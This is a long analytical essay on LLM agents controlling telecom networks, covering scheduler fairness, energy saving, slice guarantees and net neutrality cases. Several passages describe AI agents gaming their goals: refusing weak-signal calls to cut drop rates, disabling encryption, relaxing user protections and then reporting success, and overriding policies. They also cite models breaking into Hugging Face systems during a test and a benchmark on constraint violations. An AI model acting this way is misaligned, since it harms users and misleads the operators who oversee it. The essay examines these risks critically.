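The main argument for agents that only propose changes is that, if an engineer has to approve each one, a wrong diagnosis wastes some of the engineer's time, while a wrong change on a live network can disconnect a town. Liu and colleagues think few operators would let an LLM agent configure a production network directly. However, NGMN observes that waiting for people to make major decisions delays repairs, which means customers are without service for longer during an outage.

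Those who expect level 4 soon would move the human decision earlier. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, Oguz Sunay of Nokia argues for human judgment "at the governance and approval layer, rather than at every routine decision". People would decide what an agent may do and under what conditions, and the agent would act within those limits. Arjun Nanjundappa of Samsung gives the example of an agent that may modify one slice or restart one network function, so that a mistake stays contained. Both companies sell network equipment and stand to gain from more automation, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because with limits that narrow an operator can work out the worst case in advance.

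NGMN suggests widening the limits gradually as agents build a good record, much as 3GPP expected for SON. A good record is weaker evidence for an LLM agent than for a SON loop. NGMN adds that an agent that keeps learning may later fail a test it once passed, and that the industry hasn't agreed on how to certify agents. I find the case for narrow, reversible permissions much stronger than the case for a general promotion to level 4.

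Other engineers would rather leave control with fixed rules or narrow models, each trained for one job. These are fast and their behaviour is easier to predict, which is why NGMN would keep the existing radio controllers. But simple automations become complicated as they accumulate. Hossain said Elisa's early efforts had grown into a "spaghetti of automations", each tied to a single use, and by 2016–17 the company had decided that the approach would reach a limit.

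Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, argue that LLM agents should direct narrow models and leave the millisecond decisions to them. They say that a narrow model may keep making bad decisions with high confidence when conditions differ from its training data, and that it can't read the vendor's service log that would explain a fault. Their experiment measures how much text an agent must process to validate a radio network, which is relevant to cost but doesn't show whether the arrangement is safe.

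Language models specialised for telecoms may offer a compromise. AT&T has released one, and *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live*, from the mobile industry association GSMA, reports that it leads GSMA's own benchmarks, where telecom-adapted models hold the top three places. Better knowledge of telecoms should prevent some wrong commands, but it may do less to prevent other failures that Liu and colleagues saw, in which agents departed from their instructions or gave up after an unexpected response.

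The division of labour that Gajjar and Shah propose also gives language models more power than it seems to, because a small language model would rewrite the narrow controller's limits and the score that guides its training. Suppose the score counts total traffic and the speed of the slowest phone. If the language model removed the speed measure, the controller could start giving people at the edge of the cell poor service, even though its code and permitted actions had not changed. An operator that wants its staff to make such decisions has to restrict changes to the score as carefully as changes to the settings.

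## How can an agent favour the operator over users?

An agent can favour its operator over users in three ways. Suppose an operator wants an agent to reduce dropped calls.

1. The operator sets a goal that costs some users. It tells the agent to protect customers on expensive plans first, so other people's calls drop when a cell is full.
2. The goal leaves something out. The operator asks only for a lower share of dropped calls, and the agent stops connecting phones with weak signals, because a call that never starts can't drop.
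3. The agent uses a method that neither the operator nor its users would accept. It finds that some calls drop while the network renews their encryption keys, so it turns encryption off.

An operator has a strong motive to catch an agent that turns off encryption, because the operator could face fines, lawsuits and a security breach. It has a weaker motive to look for people whose phones no longer connect. Some of them may move to a rival, but until they do, the dropped-call figure improves and the cell carries less traffic. An operator that chose to favour expensive plans has little motive to intervene. If its staff compare the agent's actions with the agent's instructions, they will find that the instructions were followed.

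Favouring some users isn't always wrong, as the ambulance dispatcher's call shows. But the operator profits from some decisions about whom to favour, and operators slowed or blocked particular services for commercial reasons long before they had AI agents. If an operator learns that its agent is refusing connections because of a gap in its goal, and doesn't change the goal, the operator has chosen to accept the harm.

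### Dividing one cell between two people

Researchers often describe a scheduler's goal with a single number, α (alpha). The scheduler gives each user's speed x a value of

x^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α)

and looks for the division of airtime that makes the sum of these values as large as possible. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm of x replaces it. A higher α means that extra speed counts for less if the user already has plenty. Economists use a nearly identical formula, as *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* (2016) points out.

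*Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels* (2018) identifies three cases. Setting α to 0 maximises the total speed, and setting it to 1 gives proportional fairness. As α grows without limit, the result approaches max-min fairness, which raises the lowest speed as far as possible.

Suppose user A is near the mast and could receive 20 megabits per second (Mbit/s) with all the airtime. User B is at the edge of the cell and could receive 2 Mbit/s with all the airtime. If A gets a fraction t of the airtime and B gets the rest, A's speed is 20t and B's is 2(1 − t).

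With α = 0, the scheduler maximises 20t + 2(1 − t), which equals 2 + 18t. This grows with t, so A gets all the airtime. With α = 1, it maximises log(20t) + log(2(1 − t)). The 20 and the 2 only add constants, so the maximum is where t(1 − t) is largest, at t = 1/2. A then gets 10 Mbit/s and B gets 1 Mbit/s. For any α above zero, the ratio of A's airtime to B's is 10^((1 − α)/α), which gives the other rows of this table.

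| α | A's speed (Mbit/s) | B's speed (Mbit/s) | Average per user (Mbit/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (maximum total) | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit (max-min fairness) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The average speed is 10 Mbit/s when the scheduler maximises the total and 5.5 Mbit/s under proportional fairness, so a KPI based on the average improves when B is cut off. NGMN gives "no KPI degradation" as a condition for trusting software to optimise a radio network. If the KPI is average speed, an agent that switched from proportional fairness to the maximum total would meet that condition, because the KPI would almost double.

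Max-min fairness isn't obviously right either, since A gives up more than 18 Mbit/s so that B can gain 1.8. However, *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* also mentions networks in which a higher α doesn't reduce the total.

A working scheduler can apply α without solving any equations. At each moment it serves the phone with the highest value of

current speed ÷ (average speed so far)^α

With α = 0, the average has no effect and A gets every turn. With α = 1, each turn raises A's average, and once that is ten times B's, the two phones take equal turns. *SCAR* (2025) compared such settings in a simulated cell with 60 users, treating α = 10 as maximum fairness. Putting more weight on fairness brought the scheduler closer to NGMN's fairness requirement, while putting more weight on throughput moved it further away. NGMN is an alliance of operators, so its requirement shows they have agreed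 that the highest total throughput isn't enough.

### Adding a floor and a price

The operator could keep the goal of maximum total speed and add a floor of 0.5 Mbit/s for B. Reaching the floor takes a quarter of the airtime, which leaves A with 15 Mbit/s. B now has a connection, but whoever sets the floor decides its speed, because B never gets more than 0.5 Mbit/s. Any airtime beyond what B needs to reach the floor adds more to the total if it goes to A.

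Studies of transmission power suggest that a network can guarantee each user a minimum speed with little loss of average speed. According to *Wireless Power Control via Counterfactual Optimization of Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a standard method that maximises total speed sacrifices most of the links with poor signals. A controller trained with a minimum speed for each link raised the speed of the slowest twentieth by up to 2,740 percent over that method, though such percentages are easy to reach when the starting speed is near zero. In *State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks* (2022), a controller met the minimum for all 50 users, with a slightly lower mean speed.

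The operator might also weight each person's speed by the price they pay. The goal becomes

(A's weight × 20t) + (B's weight × 2(1 − t))

Giving all the airtime to A is worth 20 times A's weight, and giving it all to B is worth 2 times B's weight. Giving it to B is therefore worth more only when B's weight is more than ten times A's. If A pays $10 a month, B could pay $90 and still get only the floor. At $110, B would get all the airtime except what is needed for A's floor, if A has one.

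Weights have a less extreme effect under proportional fairness, which divides the airtime in proportion to them. If B pays three times as much as A, B gets three quarters of the airtime and 1.5 Mbit/s, while A gets 5 Mbit/s. At the same prices, paying more can therefore be nearly useless to B under one goal and valuable under another, and B is unlikely to know which goal the operator chose.

### Saving energy

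Suppose a small antenna near B delivers 10 Mbit/s while the main mast delivers 20 Mbit/s to A. The mast uses 1,000 watts and the small antenna uses 800. Together they deliver 30 Mbit/s for 1,800 watts, or about 17 kilobits per joule. With the small antenna off and all the mast's airtime going to A, efficiency rises to 20 kilobits per joule. An agent that maximises energy efficiency would therefore switch off the antenna that serves B.

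Researchers usually add a quality requirement to stop this, but its exact wording matters because an average can hide poor service to one user. In *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to put parts of a simulated base station to sleep. They state their limits on lost packets and low speeds for each user, but the score that trains the agent averages over groups of users. If the limit is 5 percent of packets lost, and four users in a group of five lose nothing while the fifth loses 25 percent, the average is exactly 5 percent and the score shows no violation.

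The agent with the most detailed memory of past violations saved the most energy, partly by allowing temporary violations in difficult conditions. Levina and colleagues call this using its "violation budget". An operator might reasonably accept that trade-off if the violations are brief and affect different people each time, but an average over the group can't show whether the same people are affected repeatedly.

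Masrur, Güvenç and López-Pérez (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Sleep Mode Optimization in 5G mmWave Networks*, used a different requirement in their simulation. Each base station had its own learning agent, and at least 70 percent of users had to keep 70 percent of the speed they would get with every station on. The main test had 70 users, so the requirement protected 49 of them. The score fell slightly for each additional user below the speed threshold, regardless of how far below they were.

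With seven stations, the agents delivered 0.68 megabits per joule, compared with 0.52 when every station stayed on. In a test with nine stations, throughput in the lower half of the results was slightly worse than with every station on. Masrur and colleagues attribute this to weaker coverage for people with poor signals. However, the speed that nine in ten users exceeded stayed near 6.5 Mbit/s, its level with every station on. Switching off a station also removes its interference, which helps some people nearby. The requirement would have allowed serious harm to 21 people, but the results show little sign of such harm.

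### Selling guarantees

Operators can sell a slice with a guaranteed speed, and the penalty for missing that speed then becomes part of the agent's goal. For example, B's employer might buy a guarantee of 3 Mbit/s when the radio link can deliver B at most 2, so the operator owes a refund whatever the agent does. If the refund is the same whether B gets 2 Mbit/s or nothing, the cheapest option for the operator is to give all the airtime to A and leave B with no service.

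Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, found this behaviour on real 5G equipment. They had a language model write and revise short programs that divide capacity between slices, tested each program in a simulator and kept the one with the highest score. A guaranteed slice raised the score when it met its target and lowered it when it missed, whatever the size of the miss.

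The researchers then ran the winning program with two devices, one with a guarantee of 80 Mbit/s and one without. They weakened the first device's signal until 90 percent of the cell's capacity gave it only 37.1 Mbit/s. The program then cut that device's slice to the minimum share, and the other device's speed reached 228.6 Mbit/s, compared with 158.2 Mbit/s under the best fixed division. Each test was a single run of about two minutes, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the behaviour follows directly from the score. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari note that a contract paying for partial delivery would change the best choice.

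The program is readable code, so an operator's engineers could find the rule that drops the guaranteed customer, but they would remove it only if the operator objected to its effect.

When a cell can't meet every guarantee, the highest-scoring choice may also leave out the most important customer. Suppose a hospital's slice has a weight of 3 and needs 80 percent of the cell's capacity because its signal is poor. Two shops have slices that each have a weight of 2 and need 40 percent. The cell can serve either the hospital, for a score of 3, or both shops, for a score of 4, so the highest-scoring choice is to serve the shops.

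An agent may give the lowest priority to users without guaranteed service. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes a system that settles conflicts between agents by putting contracted service first, total throughput second and efficiency third. The operator can also sell more guarantees than the network can meet. In an example from *NetInspector* (2026), a language model compared a guaranteed minimum of 40 Mbit/s with a maximum of 60 Mbit/s and reported no conflict because 40 is less than 60. It did not check whether the operator had oversold its capacity.

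### Counting complaints

Complaints come from users, but they are an unreliable measure of service quality because some people complain more readily than others. If A complains half the time when the connection is slow, and B, who is used to poor service, complains one time in twenty, an agent that minimises complaints will slow B's connection rather than A's. It will also score well if B cancels, since former customers don't complain.

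An agent may be able to reduce complaints without improving the service. *EAIR* (2026) includes a test for groups of customer-service agents in which the satisfaction score depends on how much compensation a customer receives, and the agents can see this link when they close a ticket. A network agent with the same incentive could compensate customers for a fault without fixing it. Some customers might be content with that, but those who never complained would get neither a payment nor a repair.

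### Do learning controllers harm the worst-off?

Most research on learned scheduling tries to improve overall signal quality while using less energy, according to *Recent Advances in Data-driven Intelligent Control for Wireless Communication* (2024). The survey warns that such goals may sacrifice service for a few users, but direct measurements of such losses are harder to find.

The clearest figures for individual users come from a scheduler that doesn't learn. In *ALLSTaR*, Elkael, Polese and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn published scheduling methods into working code, then tested them over the air with five devices. One method was meant to help devices with a poor signal at the edge of a cell. Compared with proportional fairness, it raised the five devices' combined speed from 79.0 to 93.3 Mbit/s, but one of the two edge devices slowed from 13.25 to 11.07 Mbit/s, while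 the other sped up slightly.

Elkael and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. The scheduler identified edge devices by their low recent speeds, so a device with a good signal could count as one after missing a few turns. The device the method was meant to help then lost airtime to devices that needed it less. An operator that looked only at the average would have seen an 18 percent improvement.

The same tests included a scheduler that always serves the device with the strongest signal, which is what α = 0 amounts to. It starved at least one device in every run.

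Some evidence also favours learning controllers. In *From Simulation to Practice* (2024), learned schedulers gave the largest gains to users with the worst radio conditions, especially when traffic came in bursts. These gains were measured against methods based on proportional fairness, which don't neglect those users.

Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026), in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, even suggest that maximising the total often improves fairness over time. That is plausible in their simulation because each user's signal strength changes at random from moment to moment, so nobody is always at the edge. Each extra watt of power also adds less speed than the one before. Neither condition helps B, because B stays at the edge of the cell and each extra second of airtime is worth as much to A as the last. Together, these results suggest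 that a controller's fairness depends on its goal and on whether the same people always have poor signals, rather than on learning itself.

### What LLM agents add

*6G Needs Agents* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) contrasts trained controllers, which optimise fixed scores, with language-model agents, which interpret a goal. NGMN likewise expects agents to receive lasting business intents and turn them into short-term goals that change with network conditions.

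This gives the agent some of the choices that people used to make when they wrote the score. Suppose an executive asks for "happier customers at lower cost". An agent could take this to mean a higher average speed, fewer complaints or fewer profitable customers leaving, and each reading would favour different people. Bilal and colleagues find that experienced operators also tend to underspecify their intents.

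Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, describe an Ericsson system in which one small language model turns an operator's request, such as "maximize user coverage while minimizing energy consumption", into objectives and constraints. A second model watches the results and, when the network can't meet strict requirements, proposes different trade-offs or adapts the objectives. After training, the first model translated 98 percent of test requests correctly, up from 11 percent. But a correct translation doesn't determine how much coverage to give up to save energy. If the second model relaxes a requirement that protected users at the edge of coverage, the system can report success against the weaker one.

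The wording of a request can also affect whether an agent accepts its goal. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) tested ten small models on 716 requests, 195 of which were invalid. The best setups rejected up to 191 of the invalid requests. When the researchers rephrased the requests realistically, the best models rejected fewer invalid ones in 15 of 16 setups.

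A language model's grasp of ordinary meaning should protect users in some cases. The model can recognise that a request for fewer dropped calls isn't a request to refuse calls, whereas a trained controller is guided only by its score. The model can also ask what the operator meant, and Bilal and colleagues describe research on assistants that ask such questions before they write a configuration.

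LLM agents can also find ways of meeting a goal that nobody thought to list or forbid. TM Forum's *The AI did not “go rogue”* (July 2026) describes a hypothetical agent told to reduce congestion as quickly as possible. The agent might send traffic through an insecure part of the network, override another of the operator's policies or use capacity that an emergency service needs. TM Forum was responding to an incident that month in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing a goal in a test.

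Tests outside telecoms suggest that pressure to meet a target can lead language models to break rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave 12 models tasks with strong performance incentives. Depending on the model, between 0 and 62.8 percent of cases involved violations of ethical, legal or safety constraints, and most models committed violations at least a quarter of the time. Some later judged their own actions to be unethical. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and newer models may behave better.

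TM Forum argues that operators should count an agent as having failed if it reaches its goal by an unauthorised or unsafe route. That is a good rule for the congestion agent in its example, but the agent could also reduce congestion by slowing every user at the edge of the cell, using only settings it has permission to change. The operator's congestion figure would improve, and the agent would break no rule unless someone had written one to protect those users. The operator could also have told the agent to slow customers on cheap plans first, which would make the agent's route fully authorised.

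### Competition and contracts

Operators already have some reasons to look after their users. An operator whose agent made service worse across a whole city would lose customers to rivals. A business with a guaranteed slice of the network can claim compensation if its contract sets a measurable target and the operator misses it.

Competition protects B less well. When B's video call freezes, B can't tell whether the cause is distance, the phone or the operator's choice of α. Each megabit for B also takes ten times as much airtime as one for A. If they pay the same price and B leaves, the operator loses one subscription but frees airtime for customers like A. A rival with a mast close to B's home would want B as a customer, but a rival whose mast is equally far away would need just as much airtime to serve B.

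Better agents could weaken this pressure further. NGMN expects them to let operators tailor service assurance to specific customers, which would help a hospital or a stadium that needs reliable service. The same tailoring could also let an operator concentrate on the customers most likely to leave and do less for those with no alternative.

A contract protects the people who have one only as well as its terms allow. The device guaranteed 80 Mbit/s had the strongest guarantee in its cell, but the program still cut its share once it couldn't meet the guarantee. Paying for partial delivery would correct that incentive, but it wouldn't help people without a guarantee, who share the same spectrum. If an operator guarantees a factory's connection, its agent may meet that guarantee by slowing the phones of people next door, who have no contract to enforce.

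## What do the net neutrality cases show?

Net neutrality is the principle that an operator should carry all internet traffic on equal terms, regardless of sender or application. Disputes over it show what operators did when software let them treat some traffic worse than the rest. None of the five cases below involved an AI agent, and in each one people chose the goal and wrote the rule.

Few people want operators to handle every packet identically, because a delay that ruins a video call makes no difference to an email. Laws therefore allow "reasonable traffic management". The European Union defines this in Regulation 2015/2120, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Telenor Magyarország Zrt. v Nemzeti Média- és Hírközlési Hatóság Elnöke* (2020). Management must be transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and based on objective technical differences between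 categories of traffic rather than commercial motives. It must not monitor specific content or last longer than necessary. An operator may go further, for example by blocking an application, only when necessary to obey the law, protect the network's security or deal with impending or exceptional congestion.

### Blocked calls and forged messages

Madison River was a rural telephone company in the United States that also sold internet access. In early 2005, some of its customers found that they couldn't make calls through Vonage, a company that carried phone calls over the internet. Internet traffic carries port numbers, which help computers direct it to the right program. According to Out-Law, Vonage investigated, found that Madison River was blocking certain ports, and temporarily sent the calls through other ports.

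Madison River allegedly began blocking internet calls in February 2005, eWeek reported. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications in the United States, opened an inquiry on 11 February and settled the case about three weeks later. Under the FCC's *Consent Decree* (2005), Madison River paid $15,000 and agreed that, for up to 30 months, it would not block internet calls. The FCC made no finding that the company had broken the law, and the decree contains no reason for the alleged blocking. Tech Monitor presumed that Madison River wanted to keep its own telephone customers. It put the number of people affected at about 300, an estimate that reportedly came from Vonage, an internet phone company.

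An FCC official named Carlisle told eWeek that consumers would notice if they couldn't get a service and would switch providers. Vonage's customers did notice, because their calls failed completely. Comcast's customers found it harder to work out what was wrong.

Comcast, then the second-largest broadband provider in the country, interfered with BitTorrent, a system for sending pieces of large files directly between users' computers. When two computers are connected, either one can send a "reset packet" to signal that something has gone wrong and the connection should end. Comcast's equipment sent reset packets to both computers, forged so that each seemed to come from the other. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008) concluded that customers had no way of knowing that Comcast had ended the connection, and that many would have blamed the software.

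Comcast's equipment ran a simple closed loop. It inspected packets to count the file-sharing uploads in an area and cut off some of them when the count passed a threshold. Comcast's stated goal was to relieve congestion, but the loop didn't measure congestion. It could cut off uploads on a nearly idle network if enough people were sharing files.

It took outsiders almost a year to establish this. Complaints reached the technology press in August 2007, and a Comcast spokesman replied that "we don't throttle any traffic." In October, the Associated Press published tests that showed the interference, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, confirmed it a month later. Comcast then said that it acted only when traffic was heavy. A customer named Robert Topolski tested his connection and found that Comcast reset about 40 percent of his BitTorrent uploads at all hours.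 In July 2008, Comcast acknowledged that its system ignored the overall level of congestion.

Topolski also worked out roughly where the equipment was. Each packet carries a counter that falls by one at every router it passes. In 18 interrupted tests, the counter had fallen by five before the reset, so the equipment was well beyond his neighbourhood and could cut off uploads in places that had no congestion.

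In August 2008, the FCC ruled by three votes to two that Comcast's practice of cutting off users of certain programs was not reasonable network management. It held that a practice that singles out applications must serve a critically important interest and fit that interest closely. The FCC assumed that relieving congestion was important enough, but found that the practice fit this aim poorly because it cut off people who used little capacity and left heavy users of other programs untouched. Comcast could have slowed the heaviest users, or charged them more, without looking at which programs they ran. The FCC added that Comcast's secrecy had made the harm worse, and that an operator's willingness to disclose a practice is one sign that it is reasonable.

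Comcast challenged the order, even though it pointed out that the FCC had imposed no fine and that the deadline for stopping was one Comcast had already set for itself. In April 2010, the D.C. Circuit vacated the order in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* because the FCC hadn't shown that it had authority over network management. The court didn't decide whether forging reset packets was reasonable.

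### Limits on "unlimited" data

The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, sued AT&T in 2014 for breaking its promise of "unlimited" data on some mobile plans. According to the FTC, the company began in 2011 to slow customers on those plans after they had used as little as 2 gigabytes in a billing period, which could make web browsing and video nearly impossible. The practice had affected more than 3.5 million customers by the time of the suit.

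Customers had noticed the slowing long before, and AT&T had received more than 190,000 calls about it, according to RCR Wireless News' *FTC claims AT&T Mobility’s ‘unlimited’ data throttling ‘unfair and deceptive’*. Some customers had received a single notice with their bill, which the FTC considered inadequate because it didn't explain how severe the slowing would be. AT&T called the allegations baseless and described the slowing as network management.

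AT&T then disputed the FTC's authority to bring the case, and an appeals court didn't settle that question until 2018. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $60 million, or about $17 for each of the 3.5 million customers. AT&T can still slow customers down under the settlement, but it must state any limit prominently next to the word "unlimited". The FTC (2019) specified that a link or pop-up would not be enough.

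A limit in a data plan's terms can still do serious harm. In July 2018, the Santa Clara County fire department sent a command vehicle to the Mendocino Complex, then the largest fire in California's history. The crew used the internet to track firefighters, engines and aircraft from across the country, which took 5 to 10 gigabytes a day. Under the vehicle's plan, Verizon slowed the connection after 25 gigabytes. In the County of Santa Clara's *Addendum to Brief for Government Petitioners* (2018), fire chief Anthony Bowden testified that the speed had fallen to 1/200 of normal or less. One crew member's own Verizon phone was downloading at 20 Mbit/s while the department's device was downloading at 0.2 Mbit/s.

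The same device had hit a limit in December 2017 and again in June 2018. After the June incident, Verizon offered to restore the device's speed for another $2 a month. On 29 July, the department's acting IT officer demanded that the company remove the limit immediately. An account manager suggested a plan that cost $99.99 for the first 20 gigabytes and $8 for each additional gigabyte. At 10 gigabytes a day, two weeks at a fire would cost about $1,060. Bowden testified that Verizon lifted the limit only after the department had moved to a more expensive plan.

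Verizon (2018) replied that it normally removed speed limits when emergency workers asked, and that its failure to do so was "a customer support mistake". According to Fox Business' *Verizon*, the county's lawyer, James Williams, said the incident showed that operators would put their economic interests ahead of public safety. The two explanations can both be true. A billing rule slowed the fire crew's connection automatically, without anyone at Verizon having to decide to do it. The exception for emergencies depended on staff, who offered another plan instead of removing the limit.

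After the story became public, Verizon removed speed caps for first responders on the west coast and in Hawaii and promised to do the same in future disasters. It was competing with AT&T for public-safety customers, as RCR Wireless News' *Feeling the heat, Verizon issues mea culpa for throttling firefighters* noted, so it also had a strong commercial reason to act quickly.

### Telenor's free applications

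Telenor Hungary advertised its unequal treatment of applications as a benefit. Its MyChat package included 1 gigabyte of data, and using six applications, including Facebook and WhatsApp, didn't count towards that limit. Telecoms lawyers call this a "zero tariff". Once a customer had used the gigabyte, Telenor slowed everything except the six applications, which still ran at full speed. Its MyMusic package gave similar treatment to four music streaming applications and six radio services.

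Hungary's regulator ordered Telenor to stop. Telenor argued that its customers had agreed to these terms, and that the regulator should have to show that the packages limited people's choices. A Budapest court referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice in September 2018. Two years later, the EU court held that slowing other applications for commercial reasons is illegal in itself, even if the customer has agreed to it, and that a regulator doesn't have to measure the effect. It also held that unequal treatment of applications counts as commercial if it isn't based on objective technical differences, so a regulator doesn't need internal evidence of a commercial motive. The court later also ruled against zero-tariff offers from Vodafone and Telekom Deutschland, according to Digital Watch's *CJEU rules ‘zero tariff’ violates open internet access regulations*.

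### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Operator | What it did | Who brought it to light | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Madison River | Blocked ports for internet calls | Customers and Vonage | About three weeks from inquiry to settlement |
| Comcast | Cut off file-sharing uploads | Subscribers, journalists and EFF | A year from press reports to the FCC's order |
| AT&T | Slowed "unlimited" plans after a set amount of data | Customers, then the FTC | Eight years from first slowing to settlement |
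| Verizon | Slowed a fire crew under a general data limit | The fire department | Eight months from the first reported slowing to a change in policy |
| Telenor | Slowed applications outside a favoured list | Telenor's own advertising | Two years from referral to judgment |

Comcast and Telenor deliberately singled out applications, and Madison River appears to have done the same. AT&T and Verizon applied a general limit to everything a customer did. They meant to slow heavy users, but there is no evidence that Verizon meant to slow firefighters.

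People outside the company exposed the problem in four of the five cases, and in the fifth, Telenor's, there was nothing to expose. Operators may catch other problems themselves, but a fault that an operator quietly fixed would leave no court record, and neither would one that nobody noticed. Comcast's case is hard to explain as a failure of internal monitoring, because the company had installed the equipment and set its threshold, and it agreed to stop only after outsiders objected.

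### The operators' side

Congestion is a real problem, and file sharing used a lot of capacity. Comcast argued that a small number of users generated a disproportionate share of traffic and that doing nothing would have made service worse for their neighbours. The FCC accepted that operators need flexibility to manage their networks and said they may block illegal content. Such blocking raises separate problems when software decides what is illegal.

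Some unequal treatment helps users too. Giving calls priority over file transfers makes the calls clearer and delays the transfers only slightly. A critic of the Comcast order, writing on CircleID, argued that an operator can't give calls priority unless it can identify them, and that inspecting packets for this purpose is harmless. The FCC objected to how Comcast had used inspection, but expressly left open whether an operator could give calls priority.

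Motives were also in dispute. BitTorrent could deliver films that competed with Comcast's video-on-demand service, so Comcast had a commercial reason to interfere with it, but the interference might simply have been a crude way to save capacity. Telenor's customers received extra data for applications that many of them presumably wanted.

These arguments justify managing traffic, but not everything the operators did. Comcast could have managed congestion by slowing heavy users at busy times, without forging messages or denying what it was doing. Telenor could have offered free data without slowing everything else once the allowance ran out, though the later German cases suggest the court is suspicious of other zero-tariff conditions too.

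### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, the FCC's power depends on how the law classifies internet access. The FCC can require equal treatment if internet access is a "telecommunications service", like a telephone line, but has much less authority if it is an "information service". The FCC classified cable internet as an information service in 2002, which left it without clear authority over Comcast. It changed internet access to a telecommunications service in 2015, back to an information service in 2017, and to a telecommunications service again in 2024.

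In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that internet access is an information service and set aside the FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules. The Supreme Court had decided the year before that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A future FCC therefore can't simply reclassify internet access again, and restoring federal rules would probably require a new law.

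State laws survived the ruling. According to the FCC (2024), roughly a dozen states had adopted their own net neutrality rules. California passed one of the strictest in September 2018, shortly after the fire department's story became public. It bans blocking, slowing and paid priority, and restricts zero tariffs. A federal appeals court refused to block it in 2022. American users' protection therefore depends partly on where they live. Nationwide, the FTC can still act against an operator that misleads its customers, as it did with AT&T.

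These rules might not have helped the fire crew, because Verizon's limit slowed all of the vehicle's traffic equally, and net neutrality rules generally let operators sell plans with different speeds and amounts of data. But Silicon UK's *Verizon Admits Throttling Firefighter Internet Access During California Blaze* noted that the repeal of the federal rules had removed a complaints process the department could have used.

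The EU's open internet rules, set out in Regulation 2015/2120, apply in every member state, and national regulators enforce them. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act, which would bring these rules into a broader telecoms law. The proposal keeps the rules' basic principles and would give the Commission a way to clarify how they apply to new kinds of service. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it becomes law.

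### Slices and paid priority

Paid priority means paying an operator to carry certain traffic ahead of the rest. The payer could be a user who wants smoother games, or a video company that wants its films to load faster than a rival's. The FCC declined in 2008 to decide whether a content company could buy priority. Its 2024 rules would have banned the practice, but the Sixth Circuit set them aside before they took effect.

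5G slices make priority easier to sell, and operators argue some services need them. A remote-controlled crane, for example, can't tolerate the delays of an ordinary connection. Operators also say unclear rules discourage investment in such products. Some operators already charge for better service. Tomás reported in July 2026 that Elisa was earning money from premium 5G connections rather than waiting for new applications.

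Opponents reply that priority in a full cell takes capacity from other users. In the earlier example, 50 video callers shared 100 Mbit/s equally and got 2 Mbit/s each, half of what they needed. If ten of them buy a slice that guarantees 4 Mbit/s each, the slice takes 40 Mbit/s and the other 40 callers get 1.5 Mbit/s each. Their calls get worse even though the operator has done nothing to them directly.

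EU law deals with this by separating internet access from specialised services. An operator may optimise a specialised service for particular content or applications if the service needs that optimisation, but the network must have enough capacity to provide the service in addition to internet access. The service can't replace internet access or reduce its general quality. A slice for the crane would probably qualify, but a slice that made one video application faster than its competitors probably would not, because ordinary internet access can carry video.

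Many cases fall between these two examples. The regulation lets users and operators agree on speeds and amounts of data, so an operator can sell a faster connection for everything a customer does online. This treats all applications equally, but it can still slow nearby users' connections when the cell is full. Whether a slice has reduced the "general quality" of internet access also depends on where and when someone measures it.

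### When there is no rule to find

Each of the five operators used a fixed rule that outsiders could eventually describe, such as a set of blocked ports, a threshold or a data limit, but an agent that decides case by case may not have one. Suppose an operator tells its agent to reduce congestion and keep profitable customers. The agent slows file backups in one district on Monday, then on Tuesday gives a lower priority to some video calls in another, because those callers rarely complain or switch provider. Nobody wrote a rule against them, and the agent may never make the same choice again.

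Users would find it much harder to detect an agent that slows occasional calls than to detect Comcast's interference with uploads. If Comcast's equipment reset 40 percent of uploads independently, the chance of ten test uploads all succeeding was 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. If an agent slows one call in 50, the chance of ten test calls all going normally is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. When a test call does slow down, ordinary congestion could explain it equally well. Measurement tools such as Wehe, which compare how a network treats different applications, face the same difficulty. Comcast's subscribers could also compare their experiences because they all had trouble with the same kind of program, a clue that people would lack if an agent slowed their calls for different reasons.

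Disclosure rules also become weaker when an agent manages traffic. Comcast's terms of use mentioned "speed and upstream and downstream rate limitations", which the FCC considered useless to an average customer. An operator with an agent could truthfully publish something equally vague, such as "our software adjusts traffic to improve the network". The operator might have nothing more specific to publish unless it recorded and studied the agent's decisions.

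The EU's test carries over better because it doesn't depend on intent. A regulator could ask whether a technical difference between two kinds of traffic justified a single decision by an agent. To answer, the operator would need a record of that decision. If it couldn't explain why its agent had slowed a call, it would struggle to show that its traffic management was transparent.

A rule against favouring applications still wouldn't protect everyone. The user at the edge of the cell, who got no airtime when the scheduler maximised total speed, lost every application equally. EU regulators might be able to help this user, because the regulation also lets them set minimum standards for service quality. A minimum speed would cover this user whether the poor service came from a scheduler, a billing rule or an agent's choice, provided the regulator measured speed for each user rather than on average.

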